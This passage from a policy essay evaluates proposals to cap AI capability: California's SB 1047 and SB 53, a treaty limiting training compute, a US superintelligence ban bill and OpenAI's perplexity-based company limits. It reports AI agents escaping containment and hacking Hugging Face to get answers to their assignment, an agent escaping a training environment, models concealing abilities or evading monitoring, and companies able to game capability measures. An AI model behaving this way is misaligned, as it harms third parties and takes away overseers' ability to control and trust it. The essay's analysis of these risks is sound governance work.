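| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
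| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 defined critical harm fairly exactly, as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, or other harms of similar severity. But its main duty, to take reasonable care, was an open standard, and no court had decided what that meant for such a model. Leaving its meaning to later judgment made sense by Kaplow's reasoning, because there were few developers and new problems each year. The drafters also tried to avoid waiting for a disaster by requiring safeguards before training and letting the state's attorney general sue over an imminent threat.

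Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047's focus on the largest models, which he wrote "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and DeepSeek's models soon gave this argument some support. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold alone can't explain why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more. A company that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have faced a $100 million fine under SB 1047, a hundred times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

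SB 53 is exact about things an outsider can check. A large developer must publish a framework and, within 30 days of any significant change to it, publish its reasons. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it doesn't specify how safe a model has to be, so a company could comply only on paper, as the nursing-home administrator described. And because of the revenue test, a new company with billions from investors but few customers could train a model above the compute threshold and not have to publish a framework.

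SB 53 resembles the reporting and review parts of the Montreal Protocol. A state department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions. But the law has no equivalent of the protocol's freeze on CFCs, a modest limit that applied to everyone while governments worked out what else to do. A comparable first step for AI might bar a large developer from releasing a model whose safeguards fail more often on a state-run test than those of its previous model. Lawmakers could adopt that limit without knowing the right level of safety, and tighten it after seeing a year of results.

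## Ways a demand for detail misleads

Someone who asks for detail will find more faults in a written plan than in an unwritten alternative, and may wrongly conclude that the alternative has fewer. California's legislators, for example, could question SB 1047 line by line, but the alternative, letting AI companies carry on as before, had no text to question.

### Questioning only one side

In some of the reactions to Plan A that Zvi collected, critics demand more detail from the plan's supporters than they give for their own views. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that governments shouldn't sacrifice property rights or create powerful institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He expected progress on alignment to continue without these measures because a product is more useful if people can control it, but he gave that mechanism only one sentence.

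Ramez Naam, another critic, called Plan A's controls authoritarian and wanted AI safety that preserves a free and decentralised society. Zvi replied that almost everyone wants this, and that Naam hadn't explained how to get it if AI becomes as capable as Plan A assumes. Naam did favour outside audits, and he listed evidence that would change his mind, such as signs that AI was about to improve very fast. But most of his alternative counts as an aim on the five-level scale.

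Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed that people who call Plan A naive about human cooperation often don't consider it naive to assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default.

A judge can correct for this by putting the same questions to both courses. The answers below are simplified.

| Question | Slow AI by treaty | Carry on as now |
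|---|---|---|
| Who has to do what? | The United States and China limit computing power and admit inspectors | Each company finds and fixes dangerous behaviour before it releases a model |
| Why would they? | Both fear losing control of AI | Customers avoid products they can't control |
| What has to be true? | Inspectors can find nearly all the chips | Dangerous behaviour shows up while people can still correct it |
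| What would show that it is failing? | A large undeclared data centre | A model that passed its company's tests does serious harm |
| What if it fails? | Years of lost benefits, and perhaps a government with too much power | Perhaps a loss of control that nobody can reverse |

Tabarrok's sentence obscures a weakness in the second column. Customers will notice a model that ignores their instructions, but they probably won't notice one that conceals an ability.

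These questions don't always favour the treaty. Suppose a judge thinks that if superintelligence is near, the treaty has a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster and the present course has 25 percent. The treaty would then probably fail, but that is no reason to prefer the present course, which is more likely to fail. If AI remains an ordinary technology, though, both courses avoid disaster and the treaty brings only disadvantages. Zvi grants that anyone who expects this should oppose Plan A.

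New government powers deserve extra suspicion because they may be permanent. Anyone judging a strategy should count that risk as part of C, the harm done if the strategy fails, but supporters of the present course should still have to answer the same questions.

Supporters of a slowdown can make one-sided demands too. When critics objected that America or China would never agree to Plan A, Zvi answered "Not with that attitude" and said that if they were right, they should find an alternative. But an engineer can show that a bridge will collapse without designing a replacement. In both cases, the demand is one-sided because the person making it hasn't tried to meet it for their own side.

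### Knowing the outcome but not the path

People can be sure that a strong chess engine will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. In the standard rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. An engine 2,000 points above an amateur should drop about one point in 100,000 games. Someone who refused to believe this without seeing the winning moves would be asking for the wrong kind of detail.

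Yet confidence that a chess engine will beat a human depends on knowing that humans and engines have a long record of games, that the engine is designed to win, and that skill can decide the result in chess. The engine might well lose if it started without its queen and rooks, and a careful child can draw with any computer at noughts and crosses.

People who worry about superintelligence use the same reasoning when they say that an AI far more capable than people, with aims opposed to theirs, would win even if nobody can say how. A judge shouldn't ask them for the AI's moves, but should ask why its aims would be opposed and why people's advantages, such as controlling its electricity, wouldn't be enough. Nobody should be as confident about this as about chess, because there is no record of contests between people and a superintelligence.

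Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point where an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on, but its alignment doesn't. His analogy is that evolution shaped people to have children, but people then became clever enough to invent birth control.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in 2022, found this too vague. He wanted to know what the AI would be computing after the turn, and why particular alignment methods would stop working. He thought that fixing every failure anyone can describe would be real progress, and was wary of dismissing that progress on the grounds that the true risk "cannot be named". Nothing could count against the existence of such a risk, so the chess argument becomes an excuse when it is used to defend one.

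Soares offered to go through other researchers' lists of training methods and to change his mind if one surprised him. But he also said his view predicts little further warning before the turn, which makes the view hard to test in time.

Hopeful forecasters can also reasonably predict an outcome without explaining how it will happen, if they have other evidence for it. Anyone could reasonably have predicted in 1995 that computers would be faster in 2000 without knowing how engineers would do it, because engineers had made computers faster for decades and were still trying. Tabarrok's claim that alignment has improved along with ability also rests on a record, but that record covers only AI systems whose work people could mostly check. Richard Ngo went beyond the record and hoped for ideas that nobody had considered yet. He admitted that this made his position seem "unfalsifiable", and added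 that it was no reason to relax.

It helps to ask both optimists and pessimists what would surprise them in the next year. A chess fan who expects a top player to beat amateurs can answer at once, because even one loss would be astonishing. A forecaster who can't think of anything isn't entitled to be confident in the forecast, whether it is hopeful or gloomy.

### Detail in the easy places

If a judge rewards detail, authors will add it where it is easiest to provide. A plan might devote forty pages to testing today's models and one sentence to what to do when a model understands the tests better than its testers do.

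Soares made a similar complaint about the whole field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He thought the hard part was keeping an AI aligned through the sharp left turn. He counted about three approaches that tackled some of it, one or two that might help if they succeeded wildly, and two that might add a little safety if someone else solved the main problem. At least nine seemed to assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. He compared the field to pandemic planners who spend most of their effort persuading people to eat healthily.

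One proposal Soares criticized was to make AI systems truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He replied that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI keep pursuing any chosen goal, and that truth is a harder goal to define than, say, making diamonds. He also criticized work by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman on getting image classifiers to ask people about ambiguous pictures, which he thought was worth doing but barely related to directing a much more capable AI.

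Several of these researchers replied that he had misjudged their aims. Armstrong wrote that asking people was a minor part of the work, which mainly aimed to have an AI generate several possible extensions of the goals in its training data, including at least one that people would survive. The truthfulness paper's appendix on alignment had a main author who said that the paper had never offered truthfulness as a way around the hard problems, and that the paper had predicted work on truthfulness would run into many of them.

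Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also worked on that paper, defended putting off the hard part. He said he couldn't see it clearly, and feared that tackling it too early would produce work he would later think had missed the point. He preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the central problem from time to time. This is a fair defence of a research programme, much like the case for funding scientists without a fixed plan, but it would be a poor one for a company about to train a dangerous model.

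Rohin Shah, later the first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, agreed that his approach mostly didn't deal with the sharp left turn. He thought the turn unlikely and was working on the futures he did expect. Ngo thought Soares's view had perhaps a 20 percent chance of being right. So someone judging a plan has to decide what the hardest part is before they can tell whether the plan omits it, and experts disagree about that.

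Christiano replied that he thought Soares was the one being vague. His centre wrote down specific ways in which an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for strategies by itself, reasoning about how to think better, or designing new algorithms. It then checked whether its methods would still work. He had found real problems this way, but none that looked fatal.

John Wentworth, another researcher whom Soares discussed, objected that the hard part may be stating the problem faithfully, in which case people who work only on what they can already state will miss it. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples, not formal mathematics. Fixing one known kind of attack doesn't make the internet secure, he argued, but cryptographers mostly make progress by working on particular attacks. If a deeper pattern exists, someone should be able to show it in at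 least one case. Wentworth called this a good reply and basically accepted it.

The most useful question for a judge is the one Soares asked of each plan: would it solve the hard problem if it met its own goals? He expected Wentworth's research on how minds form concepts to fail, but thought it would solve a big part of the problem if it succeeded. That was enough for him to welcome it, because a field with many such attempts has a reasonable chance. If 100 independent attempts each had a 2 percent chance of success, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would succeed. With four attempts, the chance would be 8 percent.

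A judge should also ask authors which step they think is most likely to fail, and read that part first. If they admit there that they don't know how to do the step, but explain how they would recognise a solution, the judge should prefer that to three pages of procedure that avoid the difficulty. Otherwise authors will learn to write procedure instead of admitting what they don't know.

### Paperwork in place of thought

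On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was safe enough to fly. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

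The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 in the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and the fatal hazard was both. The defence ministry's Nimrod team later rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading its reports.

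The safety case contained plenty of detail, but some of it was false. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases, lists the errors. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but that part had no such system. It also said the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight. The manual suggests that the false claim about fire protection may have discouraged anyone from thinking further about a fire.

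Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had not helped write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Any of them could have corrected the mistake about the pipe.

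He describes other signs that someone judging a plan for AI could look for. The document gives trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants have padded it to justify their fees or to give it a "thud factor". Its diagrams are so complicated that readers admire them instead of following the argument. Auditors check whether the authors followed the procedure, but not whether the claims are true.

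Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and making them short and easy to understand. He also said the people who run the equipment should have a major part in writing them.

A judge without technical training can also pick factual statements at random and have someone check them directly. For example, if an AI company writes that its staff can shut down every copy of a model within ten minutes, the judge should ask the night shift to do it. Ten checks will find at least one error 89 percent of the time if one statement in five is false, and 40 percent of the time if one in twenty is.

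### Plans that must stay partly secret

Publishing some details would do harm. The exact questions in a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help somebody build one. A schedule of surprise inspections is useless once the company being inspected has read it. When Rob Bensinger challenged AI companies to publish their plans, he accepted that a plan might depend on ideas for building more capable AI, which a safety-minded company wouldn't want to spread.

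He also accepted a weaker reason for leaving an idea out. A company may fear that if it explains a good but strange idea badly, readers will reject it permanently. That could justify omitting the idea from a public document, but not hiding it from a legislator who has to vote on the plan.

To an outsider, a secret plan looks the same as no plan. One clue is which parts the author withholds. A company has a reason to hide how its monitoring detects a disobedient model, since a model that learned the method might evade it. It has much less reason to hide who can order a shutdown or how quickly they can do it. If every difficult part is confidential, including who decides and what the plan costs, whoever is judging the plan should suspect that nobody has worked those parts out.

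The author can publish each step's actor, action and sign of failure, and show the method only to reviewers. The judge should choose the reviewers, because their approval is informative only if they sometimes refuse it. Suppose a judge gives a plan a 20 percent credence, and a reviewer approves 90 percent of sound plans and 30 percent of unsound ones. Approval then raises the credence to 43 percent:

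(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.43

If the reviewer approves 95 percent of plans whether they are sound or not, the credence stays at 20 percent.

QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that a reviewer's independence isn't enough. The judge should ask reviewers to state publicly what they read, how they tried to break the plan and which step they trust least. Reviewers can do this without revealing the method, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory kept permitted designs secret.

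An author can also leave a sealed and dated copy of the full plan with a court or a university, to be opened after an agreed time. This stops a company that had no plan from writing one after an accident and claiming to have followed it, though it doesn't show whether the plan is good.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Someone judging a strategy can also ask for too much agreement about why a measure is right. Suppose two legislators want AI companies to report serious incidents, one because she fears extinction and the other because he fears fraud. If the bill's sponsor insists that they first agree on the greatest danger from AI, the bill may never pass.

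Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how judges and lawyers agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling the principle behind it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this helps people with very different beliefs live together and respect one another. The liberals and conservatives who both supported old-age insurance in Lindblom's example had this kind of agreement.

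Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular cases from agreements on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", whose supporters may disagree about how it applies. People need such phrases to write constitutions. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) quotes his example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

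An AI law can specify an action without giving reasons, or it can leave the action open too, and these choices carry different risks. "Companies must report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers within 72 hours" states the required action but not the reasons for it. "Companies must develop AI responsibly" states neither, so the legislators have only postponed their dispute. Vague wording helps some treaties gain members, but it may defeat the purpose of a law that has to prevent a particular danger.

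Even the precise version of the bill leaves part of the argument for later. If the agency receives 1,000 reports a year and can investigate 50, somebody has to decide whether reports of fraud or of escaped models come first. The sponsor can look for such disputes before the vote by giving each supporter the same five imaginary reports and asking which the agency should investigate. If their answers differ, the bill should at least specify who decides.

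Buterin suggested an agreement of this kind between people who fear superintelligence and people who think the fear is exaggerated. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extreme pandemic. If enough of these appeared within some period, both sides would become much more open to slowing AI down. Both would accept the agreement because each expects to be right about whether the signs will appear.

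Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour it, because people have already rushed past several supposed red lines with little hesitation. The proposal is also easy to back out of, since the warning signs are fairly exact but "more open" commits nobody to anything. A law that takes effect automatically when the signs appear would be firmer. It could, for example, freeze the largest training runs for six months. Sceptics who are sure that the signs won't appear should have little reason to object, and if they refuse, the two sides will have learned what they actually disagree about.

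## Three proposals to cap AI capability, judged step by step

Between November 2025 and November 2026, a research institute, two members of Congress and the leaders of OpenAI each proposed a way to stop AI from becoming more capable than people can control. The institute wants a treaty, the members of Congress want an American law, and OpenAI's leaders want an agreement among AI companies.

The three proposals have similar enough aims to be judged by one goal: for ten years after adoption, nobody builds a superintelligence that people can't control. The credences below are illustrative, and apply if the proposal has been adopted and somebody would otherwise have built such a system within the ten years. Each calculation ends with a factor of 0.8 to allow for unlisted failures.

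### A treaty against large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty turns the long halt that Barnett and Scher favoured into legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the halt.

Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below what some companies were already using in 2025. People could keep using existing models. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

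An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster poses little danger with today's methods.

First, the two governments sign the agreement. Intelligence agencies and police then find the existing chips, while the few companies that make chips account for new ones. Inspectors check what owners use the chips for. Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or defeat the monitoring. The coalition uses export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside, and disrupts their projects if those measures fail.

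A government that signs would give up more capable AI for perhaps a generation, let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and promise to act against countries that refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, that inspectors might learn secrets, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers.

The research ban is the least explained critical step. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in 18 days what had taken them four years. Leading models are also closer to the limit than many people assume. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*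 (2026), a Chinese report. If the computation needed keeps falling at the estimated rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. These measures might work for human researchers, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and interviewing a scientist won't reveal what an AI agent has tried. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate much of this work, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

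The treaty could fail if a government signed it but let a security agency keep several clusters of 16 chips. Each cluster can finish a run of 10²² operations, the largest that needs no approval, in about two weeks. The agency could use existing AI models, which would still be legal, to design experiments and run them on the clusters. If after three years the models found a training method that needs a fiftieth of the computation, the agency could use one cluster to train a model that would once have taken 10²⁵ operations. The training would take less than ten months, and no inspector would see it.

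Suppose the coalition has an 80 percent chance of finding and monitoring nearly all the chips, and a 70 percent chance of enforcing the treaty for ten years. If the research ban has a 30 percent chance of working, the treaty has a 13 percent chance of succeeding (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the ban has an 80 percent chance, the treaty's chance rises to 36 percent. The estimate for the research ban changes the total most because people know far less about policing ideas than about counting chips.

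Scher and colleagues argue persuasively that without the research ban, AI would keep improving through better methods and the limits on computation would gradually stop mattering. This shows that the treaty needs the ban, but not that the ban would work. They concede that governments lack the political will to sign, but they want a text ready in case leaders become frightened, and they set out stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building.

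On the five-level scale, the draft gives a mechanism for each step in tracking chips and a chain of steps for policing research. It is vaguer about when the halt should end. One possible condition is that the field of alignment research has a record of solving its problems over several years, but the draft leaves the details open.

A trial of the research ban would help the case for the treaty more than further detail about chips would. A cooperating company could let one team hide forbidden experiments, some run by AI agents, while inspectors looked for them. If the inspectors found nearly all of the experiments, the 30 percent estimate would look much too low.

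### A law against superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their one-page official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", and people who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

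A legislator who votes for this accepts a ban with no end date, a new department that later Congresses may find hard to abolish, and a pause of unknown length for some of the country's most valuable companies.

The definition of superintelligence covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have those abilities. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. It may even be lower than Google DeepMind's bar for AGI, the top 1 percent of skilled adults, because the sponsors don't specify which humans they mean or how many domains make a broad range.

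In November 2026 the magazine Reason objected in a headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". The wording of the summary supports this objection, because today's best models write software, solve open problems in mathematics and answer medical questions better than most people can, and a prosecutor could fairly call that a broad range.

The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason. Common Dreams reported that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. In their own summary, Sanders and Casar list subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that the new agency would have companies remove. The difference matters because a company told to remove a capability would retrain its model, but if the system is prohibited, its managers may go to prison.

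Existing AI has already shown one of these abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident the sponsors cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

For the bill to work, Congress must pass it, companies must pause, the agency must write its rules, and reviewers must notice a dangerous ability before anyone completes a superintelligence. The United States must also get other countries to stop, a critical step and the least explained. The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls. The threat of prison gives American executives a strong reason to obey, but it doesn't apply to Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the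 United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A new department would probably need longer than that just to write its rules.

Suppose Congress passes the bill in 2027. Its definition seems to cover every popular chatbot, but nobody wants to switch them all off, so the new secretary announces that the department will act only against "truly superhuman" systems. The pause lasts eighteen months. By then a Chinese company has the best models, and a worried Congress allows exemptions for national security. American companies use them to resume building more capable AI, even though the ban is still law.

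Suppose the agency has a 50 percent chance of recognising a dangerous system in time, and there is a 90 percent chance that companies obey. If there is only a 10 percent chance that everyone abroad stops too, the bill succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 4 percent. Raising the chance that everyone abroad stops to 50 percent brings the result to 18 percent. If a better definition also raised the agency's chance of recognising a dangerous system to 80 percent, the range would be 6 to 29 percent.

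The sponsors' best answer about China is that its leaders would take a request to regulate more seriously from a country that had already regulated its own companies. Kokotajlo now gives the same answer for Plan A. Casar has a better answer on the definition than the one in the summary. In November, Reason reported that he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A ban on an activity avoids the question of which humans a model has to match. But AI already helps build its successors, so Congress would still have to decide how much help is illegal.

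The bill sets out a series of domestic steps, but it does little more than name an action for dealing with other countries. The sponsors could change this verdict most by explaining what happens to the pause if China hasn't agreed to stop within six months. They could also easily improve the definition by taking ten existing models and stating which would be illegal.

### What perplexity measures

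In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published the company's own figures.

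Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

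OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

Unlike the computing thresholds in existing laws, a limit on loss would also catch progress that comes from more efficient pretraining.

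However, loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on the company's behalf and showed how much this second stage matters. The figures below are from his reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The scores come from Anthropic's own index of general ability.

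| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Measuring the loss to three decimal places would not have changed that.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's own graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly three years of progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that AI laws relied too much on the idea that progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

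Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. The best improved by 13.3 points a year on an index of ability, and models with the same perplexity still improved by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent as fast. On these figures a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though the share of progress that remains might be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, which might improve faster than this under a limit because they could move money from pretraining to other methods.

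Some problems with perplexity are easy to fix. If a second company's model also gives the four-token text a probability of 1/256, but splits it into eight tokens, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this objection because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Companies can avoid this problem by dividing by the text's length instead of the number of tokens.

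Cheating is harder to prevent, because a company under such a limit benefits from a worse score. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, so that its loss is 0.69. If the company alters it to give one correct token in a hundred a probability of one in a million, the loss rises to 0.82, though the model predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before. That rise is larger than the gap between 0.76, where models began to solve open problems, and 0.68. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but can still be arbitrarily capable.

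Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss alone could make AI more dangerous, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his evidence is that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

As it stands, OpenAI's proposal would commit a company to very little. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) reads the proposal as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits.

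Companies would first agree on a measure of capability and a limit, and each would test its own models. A company that reached the limit would stop. Before the companies agreed on the next limit, researchers would have to reach some milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of monitoring what models write while they reason.

The least explained critical step is the one where a company stops. A rival may be weeks behind, no law requires the company to stop, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise of this kind. OpenAI's best answer is that it has stopped once, in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a sealed-off training environment. This is better evidence than a promise, but OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, and a common limit would take away that choice.

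The companies may also have little time to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a company's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

The agreement could fail even if everyone signed it in good faith. Suppose five companies promise to stop at a loss of 0.70, each measuring on its own private code. One of them gets 0.69, but its engineers suspect that some of the test code leaked into the training data, which would make the loss look too low. They replace the test with newer code, get 0.72 and carry on. Because the code is private, outsiders can't tell whether the engineers are right about the leak.

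Suppose the yardstick has a 50 percent chance of catching a dangerous model, and there is a 50 percent chance that every developer near the frontier takes part. If companies that reach the limit have a 10 percent chance of stopping, the agreement's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 2 percent. If outside inspectors and a penalty raised the chance of stopping to 60 percent, the agreement's chance of success would be 12 percent. The choice of yardstick matters less. With a 30 percent chance of stopping, raising the yardstick's chance of catching a dangerous model from 30 to 70 percent raises the agreement's chance of success only from about 4 to 8 percent.

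Along with loss, Kaplan would track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would deal with the cases of o3 and GPT-4.5. The Rupture Brief adds that he suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, an idea missing from both of OpenAI's essays. That suggestion is more valuable than the extra measures because it makes it harder for a company to quietly change its test. But each measure would still need a number at which the company has to stop, and someone with the power to enforce that.

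OpenAI's staff have a fair reply to complaints about missing details. Davidmanheim reports that several of them said they weren't yet making a specific proposal, and that companies could easily adjust the measure. Pachocki had also written about limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". So the proposal is a named action, even though its measurements are the most exact of the three.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, objected to any limit on models' abilities and said he would rather limit computing power. He argued that companies would keep finding better training methods during a limit on abilities, and that these could produce a sudden jump in ability once the limit ended or someone stole the methods. He also doubted that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for the treaty as well.

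### The results compared

| | Draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Company limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acceptance commits people to | Perhaps decades without more capable AI, foreign inspections, and action against countries that refuse | A permanent American ban, a new department and a pause of unknown length | Stopping at a limit nobody has set yet |
| Level of specificity | Mechanism for each step on chips, chain of steps on research | Chain of steps at home, named action abroad | Named action |
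| Least explained critical step | Detecting banned research | Getting other countries to stop | Making a company stop when rivals are close |
| Illustrative credence | 13–36% | 4–18% | 2–12% |
| Assumption that moves it most | The research ban works | Developers abroad stop too | Companies stop at the limit |
| Detail that would most change the verdict | Results of a trial in which inspectors look for hidden research | What happens to the pause if China doesn't agree | Who checks the scores, and what a company loses by going on |

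The treaty has the best chance of working once adopted, but it would also impose the largest unnecessary burden if the danger turned out to be small. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate it, but the decision also depends on how likely the treaty is to prevent extinction. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and the treaty has a 25 percent chance of preventing it, signing prevents a disaster in 2.5 percent of cases and imposes a large burden in almost all of them. Some governments might still think that worthwhile when the disaster is extinction. A government that doesn't can begin with the early stages, such as tracking chips and testing inspections, which are far less burdensome and would show whether the later stages could work.

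Congress should send the bill back for redrafting. As summarised, it is permanent and has at most an 18 percent chance of success. The sponsors could fix the weakness in its definition within a few weeks, and they could also make the pause expire unless Congress renews it.

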